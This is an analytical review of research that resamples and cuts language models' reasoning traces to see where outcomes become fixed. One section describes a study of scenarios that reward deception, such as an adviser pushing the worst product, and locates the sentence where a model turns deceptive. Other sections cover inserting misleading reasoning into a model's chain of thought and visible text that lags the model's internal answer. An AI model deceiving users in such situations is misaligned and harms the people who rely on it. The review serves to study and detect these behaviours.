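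The team calls this the "Beginning Lock-in Effect" and defines it as good openings doing better than no fixed opening and bad openings doing worse. The formulas give that ordering whenever openings differ at all in their success rates, so the size of the gap is more informative. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy changes sharply once the prefix reaches 15% of the solution and levels off at 35%, and they conclude that the effect is essentially complete by then. Accuracy can't stay level to the end, though, because a prefix that contains the whole solution leaves nothing to resample.

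### How often an answer comes back

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut traces much later and asked whether the original answer would return. They kept the first 75% of each trace's tokens and generated one new ending. If a is the original answer, ã the answer after the new ending, and a* the correct answer, the two reproduction rates are

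r_C = P(ã = a | a = a*)

r_W = P(ã = a | a ≠ a*)

so r_C is how often a right answer comes back, and r_W is how often a wrong one does. The team measured both for five reasoning models on four sets of science and mathematics problems. They averaged over problems for which the model had produced at least one right and one wrong answer, so the comparison is within each problem. The ranges across the five models were:

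| Benchmark | Right answer returns (r_C) | Same wrong answer returns (r_W) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0–66.0% | 14.0–37.5% | 7.4–43.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 74.5–87.8% | 29.7–49.6% | 29.7–48.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 69.5–95.5% | 26.1–61.7% | 26.3–51.1 |
| Brumo 2025 | 75.6–83.8% | 15.3–56.7% | 26.6–60.3 |

These results are strong evidence against a hard constraint. In 17 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, more than half of the wrong answers changed even though the model kept three-quarters of its reasoning. The new answer could also be wrong. Right answers were more stable, and gpt-oss-120b reached them again 95.5% of the time on AIME. Some of that stability may come from traces that had already settled on an answer before the cut. Scalena and colleagues found that further steps can have little effect after that point.

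Some of the gap between r_C and r_W would appear even if the prefix had no effect, so the gap alone doesn't show that correct reasoning constrains a model more than incorrect reasoning does. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time and spreads its other attempts evenly over five wrong answers. A fresh attempt, with no prefix, would match an earlier right answer 50% of the time and an earlier wrong one only 10% of the time. This 40-point gap comes entirely from the scatter of the wrong answers. To measure what the prefix adds, researchers would need to subtract the match rates for fresh attempts.

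If the cut always comes at the same token position, the original ending and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, given the saved prefix. When there are only two possible answers, changes from right to wrong must then be exactly as common as changes from wrong to right. Resampling is therefore more likely to reproduce the more common answer than the less common one, whether or not it is correct.

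This weakens a theorem that Iwase and colleagues offer in support of their method, which gives more weight in a vote to answers that return. They prove that, with two possible answers, weighted voting can find the right one even when it is less common, provided that r_C is greater than r_W. But with cuts at a fixed position, r_C can't be greater than r_W when the right answer is less common. This argument doesn't apply exactly to their experiments, because their cuts depend on the length of each trace, and therefore partly on its ending, and because most of their problems allow more than two answers. It also doesn't undermine their measurements, in which weighted voting typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting to reach the same accuracy.

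### Where a trace turns towards deception

Cutting every trace at 15% or 75% can't show where its outcome changed. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the sentence at which a model becomes much more likely to deceive someone. They built five situations in which deception pays:

- a card player announces the rank of cards laid face down
- a maze guide earns money for each instruction
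- a financial adviser earns the highest commission on the worst product
- a used-car seller knows about defects that the buyer doesn't
- a job candidate can claim to have a better offer elsewhere

The prompts never ask for deception. Each trace's label comes from checking what the model does against the hidden facts, such as the cards it actually played. For each starting state, the researchers sampled several traces and kept one that ended honestly and one that ended in deception.

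They then used 50 branches to estimate the deception rate after a given sentence. Testing every sentence would have taken a lot of compute, so they searched for the important ones. In each deceptive trace, they used a binary search to look for the earliest prefix from which more than half of the branches deceive. They then ran eight more rounds, testing points inside the interval with the largest rise in the deception rate. The search tested an average of 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, while the traces averaged between 43 and 70 sentences.

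The collection contains 100,000 traces, about 1.46 million tested sentences and more than 94.1 million continuations from four models with public weights and 7 to 20 billion parameters. It has far more data per model than most resampling experiments, but all four models are small by current standards.

A deceptive commitment juncture is a sentence that raises the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points. These junctures appeared in 58.2% of deceptive traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 16.0% of those from gpt-oss-20b. On average, the first juncture came 57% to 67% of the way through the trace, depending on the model. Sharp turns towards honesty appeared in 21% to 71% of honest traces, and also tended to come in the second half.

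Sampling noise explains little of this. With 50 branches on each side, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 10 points, so 30 points is at least three standard errors. If the true rate never changed, a search with about 14 comparisons would find a false rise in about 2% of traces.

A juncture is not necessarily a point of no return, despite the paper's title. A sentence that raises the deception rate from 10% to 45% counts as a juncture, but most branches after it still end honestly. A trace that starts at 90% may have no juncture, because its outcome was nearly settled from the beginning. Deceptive traces may also lack a detected juncture because the rate rose gradually or the search missed a jump. To show a point of no return, a researcher would need to find that the rate stays close to 100% after a given sentence.

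People could often recognise the junctures. Merrill and Srivastava showed online workers 100 excerpts from deceptive traces, with five workers per excerpt. The majority predicted deception for 26.1% of the excerpts that stopped just before the juncture and 78.7% of those that included it. In another test, they asked workers to mark the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. The workers chose "no clear decision yet" in 34.2% of responses, but when they chose a sentence, the majority almost always agreed with the automatic method.

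However, the wording of junctures does not carry over well from one situation to another. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four situations and tested them on the fifth, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only words scored at most 0.544, while those that used attention patterns and activations scored between 0.70 and 0.76. The researchers also identified a small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Replacing these heads' activity with values from an honest branch made the tokens of the deceptive sentence 46% to 75% less likely in the card game, and less likely in the other situations too. These results make it more plausible that the junctures reflect a change inside the model as well as in the text.

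The change may not always be towards deception. In the maze, any recommended move that is not on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is an ordinary navigation mistake. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge this and also caution that the junctures depend on the 30-point threshold and on how the program divides a trace into sentences.

### How the answer changes along a trace

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) studied how the answers of five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models to multiple-choice questions changed during reasoning. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, forced the model to answer with one letter, and recorded the probability of each option. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, with the steepest gains after the 60% mark. On 7–11% of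 the questions, a model was right with no reasoning but wrong with the full trace.

The team also checked whether the content of the saved text mattered, or only its length and style. Across both benchmarks, the models' own full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. The same number of random tokens changed it by between −4 and +4 points. Reasoning about a different question changed it by between −18 and +3 points, and the original tokens in random order raised it by between 0.3 and 11 points. The models were therefore using the content of the reasoning about the question, not just responding to the text's length and style.

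Forced answers can also be wrong simply because of formatting. Qwen3-8B often put its answer in a LaTeX box at the end of its reasoning, which made the letter "A" more likely when the researchers asked for a single token. As a result, its measured accuracy was lower at the end of the trace than at the 90% mark.

These tests don't show whether the model could still change course. To find out, Ballon and colleagues gave partial traces from one model to another, usually stronger, model. They used only cases in which the first model's forced answer at the cut was wrong. The second model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. The ranges below cover the different pairs of models on GPQA Diamond:

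| Second model's answer | After 20% of the trace | After 80% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right, when forced | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% |
| Right, after more reasoning | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% |
| Same wrong answer, when forced | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% |
| Same wrong answer, after more reasoning | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |

Results on MMLU-Pro, a larger set of questions, were similar. A model that looks stuck when forced to answer can often find the right answer if allowed to keep reasoning, even after reading most of a bad trace.

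Recovery was less common with longer prefixes, which suggests that more text in a wrong direction has a stronger effect. But the two columns also cover different questions, because the first model had some questions wrong at 20% that it had solved by 80%, and the 80% column excludes these. The remaining questions are probably harder, so the second model might do worse on them even without a misleading prefix.

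### Recovering from wrong or irrelevant steps

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found much weaker recovery. Yang, Lee and colleagues began models' reasoning with four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question. The models, R1-Distill versions with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could reason freely from there.

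Without any insertion, every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on average. All four kinds of inserted text reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92% relative to the model's original accuracy. The models could usually recognise the problem when asked directly. Large models were almost perfect at judging whether reasoning addressed the question, but they still followed irrelevant reasoning when it appeared as their own.

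Yang and colleagues found that larger models did not recover better from short irrelevant insertions. When they inserted the first 10% of the reasoning about a different question, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. In two other model families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse.

They read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model on these short insertions. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning. In 29, it re-examined its work at least once, but only checked details of the wrong problem. Words like "wait" in a trace are therefore not good evidence that a model has reconsidered its overall direction. In 30 successful cases, the model noticed the mismatch 16 times, worked the problem out in its final response 9 times, and was right by chance 5 times.

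Explicit prompts to reconsider helped only partly. An instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch. These gains are larger than the 9.2 points that Sun and colleagues found, although the inserted text, models and problems differ too much for a direct comparison.

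*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that reasoning models are much more robust. The researchers altered models' own chains of thought at fixed points in seven ways, ranging from harmless to adversarial, on mathematics, science and logic tasks. The models reliably recovered from most of these changes. Larger models recovered better, and earlier changes did more damage.

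Several of the interventions led models to express doubt, which seems to have been an important part of that recovery. Paraphrasing the chain of thought made expressions of doubt less common and lowered accuracy, even though a paraphrase should keep the meaning. Recovering from irrelevant or adversarial text sometimes made the chain of thought more than three times as long, so researchers who limit the length of continuations could mistake slow recovery for no recovery.

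The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues put unhelpful text at the very beginning, so the model had no earlier work of its own to return to. In the hardest conditions, this text was a complete solution with a final answer. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning already under way, so correct steps could remain in the context. This would also explain why early interventions did more damage. The contradictory results on model size are harder to reconcile, but the finding that larger models recover worse comes from inserting a short passage about an unrelated question, so it shouldn't be applied to errors in general.

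Inserted text can also have a very strong effect without deciding every outcome. In an experiment reported in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), over 99% of ordinary responses included a particular expected element. The researchers then inserted hints into the reasoning to steer the models away from it. Two Qwen models kept the element in fewer than 15% of responses. The hints constrained DeepSeek-R1 much less. It kept the element in about 26% of responses when the hint was extreme and 44% when it was plausible.

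All of these insertion experiments use some text from outside the model's own reasoning, which a model may treat differently. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) instead examines models' own mistakes. When the researchers detected no failure in a trace, accuracy was 96% to 99%. When they detected at least one, reasoning models still reached the right answer 23.0% of the time on VisualPuzzles, a set of visual logic problems, and about 46% of the time on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images.

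On tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from their mistakes two to three times as often as models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. They recovered less often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, so recovery depends on the task as well as the model.

Spontaneous mistakes are more realistic than inserted ones, but comparing traces with and without them does not isolate their effect. Difficult questions produce more mistakes and more wrong answers, so traces with mistakes would end in wrong answers more often even if each mistake were easy to undo. Resampling from just before and just after a spontaneous mistake could separate the effect of the mistake from that of the question's difficulty.

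## Is it the prefix that helps, or only the extra computation?

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of the branches from an early cut and 80% of those from a later one. The text between the cuts may contain an idea that the model rarely finds. But the success rate can also rise without any such idea, because researchers limit how many tokens each branch can use, and a later cut leaves less work to fit within the limit. If a routine solution takes 3,000 tokens and every branch gets 1,000, branches from token 500 will run out of tokens, while most branches from token 2,100 will finish.

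*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) describes this difficulty in its early tests. Ministral-3, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, seemed to have breakthroughs partway through its solutions when each branch could use about 1,000 tokens. With 4,096 tokens per branch, it solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens, barely enough to begin restating the question.

### A restart with the same number of tokens

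Bulut's remedy is to compare each prefix with fresh attempts that get the same total number of tokens:

1. Cut a trace after t tokens and sample four branches, each with up to B = 1,024 more tokens of reasoning and 512 for the answer. The share that end in the right answer is p(t; B).
2. Have the model solve the problem from the prompt alone, with limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and four attempts at each. The success rates form the restart curve, R(C), where C is the limit. Interpolation fills in the values between the four limits.
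3. Subtract the restart rate at the same total: adv(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B).
4. Find the budget-fit time, which is the first cut where p reaches 0.75 and is still at least that high at the next cut. The prefix-value time is the first such cut where the advantage is also at least 0.5.

The table shows an invented problem with 1,000 tokens per branch. The branches are the same in both versions, but the restarts differ.

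| Cut after | Branches right | Total tokens | Restarts right, version A | Advantage, in points | Restarts right, version B | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 1,500 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 2,000 | 20% | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 75% | 3,000 | 70% | 5 | 10% | 65 |
| 3,000 | 85% | 4,000 | 85% | 0 | 10% | 75 |

The budget-fit time is 2,000 tokens in both versions, so a researcher without the restart columns would report a breakthrough at that point in both. In version A, a fresh attempt with 3,000 tokens does almost as well as continuing from the prefix, so there is no prefix-value time. In version B, fresh attempts nearly always fail, so the prefix-value time is also 2,000 tokens.

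A fresh attempt with 3,000 tokens is the same thing as a randomly drawn 2,000-token prefix followed by a 1,000-token continuation. Averaged over all the prefixes that the model might write, therefore,

average of p(t; B) = R(t + B)

as long as attempts that finish before the cut count too and the model doesn't know its limit. The average advantage is then exactly zero. Any rise in the average success rate at later cuts comes from the extra tokens, and the advantage of a particular prefix measures how much better it is than a typical prefix of the same length.

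### One large advantage in 178 pairs

Bulut tested two small models, Ministral-3 and Gemma-4 E4B, on 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty, with one trace for each of the 178 problem-model pairs. The prefix had an advantage of at least 0.5 in only three pairs. In two of these, fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens reached the 75% threshold. They did not reach it in the third, a Gemma-4 trace cut after 896 tokens, where the prefix had an advantage of 0.75.

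The data don't establish that such prefixes are as rare as 1 in 178. Bulut classified 84 pairs as unsolved, and in another 43 the model reached the threshold from a prefix of at most 16 tokens. That leaves 51 pairs in which a longer prefix could have made the difference. The rules also exclude any advantage that appears only at a trace's last cut, because no later cut can confirm it.

Some of those last cuts are the best evidence that prefixes help. In 13 of Ministral-3's traces, the success rate reached the threshold only at the last cut, and four more branches confirmed it. Restarts with the same total number of tokens were available for nine of the 13, and the prefix did better in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. The other four cuts came at token 8,192, so a matched restart would have needed 9,216 tokens, more than Bulut had tested. Compared with restarts of 8,192 tokens, the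 prefix did better in two cases and tied in two.

However, restarts with 8,192 tokens reached the threshold in 11 of the 13 pairs and equaled the prefix's success rate in nine. For example, a 4,096-token prefix with 1,024 more tokens might succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a restart with 5,120 tokens and 80% for a restart with 8,192. The prefix then saves about 3,000 tokens but doesn't lead to a solution that the model couldn't otherwise reach. This is how the prefix can outperform restarts in all nine matched comparisons but almost never meet the stricter test.

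The nine wins are also less surprising than they look, because Bulut chose these 13 prefixes for their branches' high success rates. Since the average advantage is zero, prefixes chosen this way should usually beat the average, while a random sample of prefixes would not win every time.

Restarting from scratch with a higher token limit helped Ministral-3 much more than Gemma-4. On the main group of problems, excluding those solved almost at once, Ministral-3 could solve 0% from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12%. A late rise in Ministral-3's success is therefore much more likely to be a budget effect than a late rise in Gemma-4's.

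With only four to eight attempts per cut, the results are noisy. If a prefix and a restart both succeed half the time, four attempts at each will meet both thresholds by chance about 12% of the time at any one cut. Requiring the next cut to reach 75% as well makes such false positives less likely. The one positive case could still be a fluke, because it came from the problems Bulut used to develop the method, and the 98 pairs collected after the rules were final produced no others.

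Bulut tested both models only on mathematics, with their weights stored at reduced (4-bit) precision. Larger models on harder problems might depend more on finding a rare idea, and Bulut suggests testing a large reasoning model next. Even when continuing from a prefix has no advantage at equal token counts, it can make sense if the prefix is already saved, because the model then has to generate only the continuation.

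### Starting from an empty prefix

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, made a simpler comparison with larger models. They sampled eight branches from each prefix and averaged the branches' success. For the empty prefix, they generated eight complete solutions and took the most common answer. They included only problems that the model had solved at least once in four full attempts.

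| Model and benchmark | Empty prefix | First 10% of the trace | First 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with thinking, MATH-500 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking, GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B without thinking, GPQA Diamond | 59.2% | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 78.3% | 81.7% | 87.1% |

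On MATH, an empty prefix did nearly as well as the first tenth of a trace, while on GPQA, half a trace improved results by as much as 8.8 points. Wang and Zhu conclude that a prefix mainly saves tokens on easier problems but contributes something irreplaceable on harder ones. Their table provides little support for this conclusion, because the one model tested on both benchmarks gained slightly more from half a trace on MATH (6.4 points) than on GPQA (5.9).

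The choice of problems also favours the prefixes. Suppose a model solves each problem 25% of the time, and only problems with at least one success in four attempts are kept. Each of those attempts then has a 37% chance of being right. If the prefixes come from those attempts, they come from better traces, on average, than fresh attempts would produce. Comparing a majority vote with an average adds another distortion, which can go either way because voting raises the score when the right answer is the most common one and lowers it when a wrong answer is.

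The GPQA baseline has a more serious problem. Wang and Zhu report that single complete traces from Qwen3-32B with thinking were right on 81% of all GPQA problems. Yet the vote among eight fresh solutions scored 71.5% on only the solvable problems, and 53.0% on the whole benchmark, according to another of their tables. The missing prefix can't explain the gap, because the single traces didn't have one either. Something else, perhaps a token limit or the way the team extracted answers, must have lowered the fresh scores.

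The paper's larger estimates depend on the same baseline. In the text, fresh voting scores 14 to 20 points below the prefix-based method on GPQA, while the table gives gaps of 19.7 to 36.9 points. The 8.8-point estimate is more cautious but may still overstate what the prefix contributes.

### When starting again is better than continuing

If some prefixes raise the success rate above average, others must lower it. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut wrong solutions from two small models at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, then compared how often the models succeeded when continuing from the cut and when starting from scratch. They counted how often the success rate fell by more than 25% or 75% relative to the from-scratch rate. Large drops were more common with longer prefixes, and most wrong solutions already showed a drop at the 20% cut.

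They interpret this as evidence that models rarely recover from a bad start. But they did not match the token totals. Like Sun and colleagues, they also chose prefixes by how the original solutions ended, and that selection by itself produces a drop. The comparison gives a good reason to abandon some attempts, but it doesn't measure how strongly a typical prefix constrains what follows.

The team then trained models to decide when to start again. At any point, the model can write that it would be better to redo the question, which ends the attempt. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A restart earns the estimated chance that starting again would eventually give the right answer:

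reward for restarting = P(correct) × (1 − P(restart)ⁿ) / (1 − P(restart))

where n is the maximum number of restarts, which the team set at 5. If attempts end correctly 40% of the time, incorrectly 30% and in another restart 30%, the reward is 0.57. Training therefore encourages the model to continue only when its current attempt has a better than 57% chance of success.

The method estimates these probabilities from branches of other prefixes of the same problem. This works because branches from randomly chosen prefixes succeed, on average, as often as fresh attempts. The team checked the results against 1,024 independent samples per question and found that the estimates became more accurate with more prefixes and more branches.

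Training raised the share of restarts from 0.5% to over 30%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning method, at a similar training cost. But the models could keep restarting until they gave an answer, so some of this gain may come from extra computation at test time. When Wang and colleagues counted each restart as one sample and took a majority vote, their method did worse than DAPO with few samples and was consistently better only with more than 64. Their method also did better in a separate comparison by tokens used, on AIME 2025.

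### When earlier attempts could beat fresh ones

A restart throws away whatever the failed attempt revealed. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyzes mathematically when it is worth keeping failed attempts in the context. In its model, a solution has up to n steps, with at most W options at each. If each step is right 80% of the time, a 40-step solution succeeds about once in 7,500 independent attempts.

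After each failure, the model marks one step as wrong and lowers its score by a fixed amount, η, which multiplies the step's odds relative to the alternatives by e^(−η). Marking the first wrong step makes everything that follows from it less likely, so it affects more continuations than marking a late step, which has only a few.

The benefit therefore depends on how early the model can locate its mistakes. If it marks only steps in the second half until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, the chance of a right first step stays the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, provided that every wrong path keeps branching. For 40 steps, that is more than a million attempts. If the model instead finds the earliest mistake with probability p_r once it has repeated that mistake a few times, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to

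n × W × log(1/γ) / (p_r × η)

where γ is the lowest chance of choosing a right next step. The full bound has two further terms, for the repeated mistakes and for how certain of success one wants to be. The required number of attempts then grows polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas independent sampling can require exponentially many.

Bulut presents the restart results as an example of the case with no benefit. The connection is loose, because the theorem is about whole failed attempts with comments on what went wrong, and a truncated prefix may contain neither. The theorem also compares one long run with many short independent ones, while Bulut gives the fresh attempt as many tokens as the prefix and its continuation together. The theory is more useful for showing that a prefix would need to contain information that rules out early mistakes to be especially valuable.

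Wolf and colleagues also measured success rates from prefixes of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2025. The rates generally rose towards 100% along successful traces and stayed low along failed ones. Sorting traces by their endings would again produce much of this pattern alone. The changes around self-corrections are more informative. Most were small, some reduced the chance of success, and a few increased it greatly. The theory also assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has rejected, but the tested models sometimes did so repeatedly, which Wolf and colleagues describe as a major cause of failure.

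### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Researchers have also reported that they can predict from a model's early activations whether an attempt will succeed, which would suggest that even a short prefix largely determines the outcome. Bulut argues that many of these predictions may only reflect how hard the problem is. Their accuracy is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

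Imagine two problems, one that a model solves 90% of the time and one that it solves 10% of the time, with equally many attempts at each. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy problem a high score and every attempt at the hard one a low score has an AUROC of 0.90, without reading any of the reasoning. In general,

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

where λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same problem. With only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the score can't distinguish a promising attempt from an easy question.

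Bulut used 192,315 published DeepSeek-R1 solutions to predict each attempt's success from the other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for predictors that use a model's internal states. For 92% of the problems, only one other attempt was available.

A second dataset had 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe that read the model's activations at the fourth token scored 0.849 across problems, close to a published result of 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the same probe scored 0.496, no better than guessing. It did no better at any of nine later points, up to token 512.

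A separate test on Ministral-3 and Gemma-4 was less conclusive. Bulut predicted success from the problem's text, topic and difficulty level, then added 15 statistics from the first 512 tokens of the attempt. This raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change was −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

Early tokens sometimes carry information about the attempt itself. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of the probes could distinguish successes from failures fairly well at the fourth token. In two of those three problems, the failed attempts were only a quarter to a sixth as long as the successful ones because the model had gone almost straight to an answer.

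## Do branches contain different reasoning or new wording for a settled answer?

Once a model has settled on an answer, its branches can differ in every sentence and still reach that answer. Suppose a researcher cuts the counting trace after its last sentence, which gives 33, and lets the model continue. One branch might redo the subtraction, another might list the multiples of 12 as a check, and a third might begin "Wait, did I include 100?", but nearly all branches will end in 33. Varied text is therefore weak evidence of varied reasoning, especially when the cut comes late.

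### Where the answer stops changing

Scalena and colleagues looked for the point where an answer becomes stable in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. The team cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise:

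i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They kept only traces in which reasoning made a clear difference. The model had to be wrong without any reasoning, and the full trace had to raise its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

The rise in confidence is usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the largest rise depended more on the model than on the task. It came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for Gemma and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. From that point on, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values in every trace. Yet sentences after the rise opened with words like "wait" and "but" about as often as sentences before it.

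To test whether the later steps matter, the team changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction and forced the model to answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. When they changed 50%, the corresponding figures were 27% and 72%.

This comparison is biased towards finding the later steps irrelevant. When the team corrupted the early text, the model saw nothing else, but when they corrupted the later text, it could still rely on the intact early derivation. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that text. Scalena and colleagues conclude that steps after the boundary have no causal influence on the answer, though they caution that these steps may have other functions,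 such as adjusting the model's confidence. A safer reading is that the later steps, as written, don't change the answer because they agree with it.

### Answers that are readable before the text reaches them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer partway through a trace: training a probe on the model's activations, forcing the model to answer at that point, and having a separate language model read the text so far and report which option, if any, the reasoning had reached. The paper tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and on a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall.

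On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the first step, while the reader caught up much later. The team scored this mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed along the trace, where 0 means they changed together. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA, so its text closely matched its internal state on the harder questions. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. Difficulty clearly matters, but the difference between the two models on GPQA also fits the finding by Scalena and colleagues that the model matters a great deal.

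In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe started with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that. In one of these traces, for a question about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Branches from such a trace might discuss the options in any order, but probably few would choose a different answer.

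The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* describes backtracking and "aha" moments as occurring almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in confidence. The counts for R1 on MMLU show a weaker contrast, with such moments making up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the others. They also did not reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's confidence. A "wait" is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is still open.

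### Scoring each step's effect on the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of single steps by changing the numbers in them slightly. They forced an answer after the step under four conditions, with the step either original or altered and the preceding text either original or altered. Their True-Thinking Score averages two differences:

TTS = ½ × ( |S₁(1) − S₀(1)| + |S₁(0) − S₀(0)| )

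S is the probability of the answer that the full trace gives. The subscript is 1 for the original step and 0 for the altered one, and the number in brackets is 1 for intact preceding text and 0 for corrupted text. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.20 to 0.10 when it is corrupted. The score is then (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. The second difference covers cases where either of two steps is enough to reach the answer, so altering one has no effect while the other is intact.

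Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

High- and low-scoring steps were mixed throughout the traces, and later steps scored higher on average. This seems to contradict the idea that the early steps are useful and the later ones are not. The forced answer probably explains the pattern, because a plan earns little credit when the model has to answer before carrying it out. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model would have reached the same answer if it had written something else at that point. A late check that repeats the whole calculation can score well because it restores the answer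 when the earlier text is corrupted, even if the model would have reached the same answer without the check.

The share of decorative steps also depends on how a program divides the text into steps. Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)* repeated the measurement on 50 MATH problems with three other models and found that 35% to 59% of steps were decorative. Of the steps where the model checks its own work, 36% to 57% were decorative, compared with 12% to 21% in the original work. Thinking Machines attributes this difference to its shorter steps, which separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the calculation that follows.

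The replication also measured the probability of the correct answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the model's own final answer. The three models got 30% to 42% of the problems wrong, and on these, nearly every step scored close to zero. This inflates the share of steps counted as decorative, because a step that leads a model to a wrong answer hardly changes the probability of the right one.

### When a forced answer and a continuation disagree

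All three studies rely on the answer a model would give if it stopped reasoning, or on a probe's estimate of its final answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compared the answers a model gives when forced to stop with fresh continuations from the same points. Their "commitment" is the probability that the forced answer is right, and their "verdict" is the probability that the model will end with the right answer if it continues. Two traces can both have a verdict of 50% while one has a commitment of 75% and the other 25%.

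The two probabilities also behave differently along a trace. The branches' success rate before a step already averages over all the steps the model might write next, so it can't have a predictable trend. But the probability that a forced answer is correct can rise steadily as the model works through the problem.

Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model was right without reasoning, so the forced answer had to change somewhere in each remaining trace. The commitment boundary shows when an answer becomes available, but the outcome may have been nearly certain long before. If so, even branches from well before the boundary would be different routes to the same answer.

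Resampling can also change an answer that seemed settled. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model gave the right answer when forced to answer, and sampled four continuations from each. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average across all 379. But at the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer, the new continuations kept the right one just 47.9% of the time.

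They then inserted a false correction at 90 points, which told the model that it had made an error and named a wrong answer:

| | Right answer | The suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced immediately | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| After continuing | 93.6% | 5.0% |

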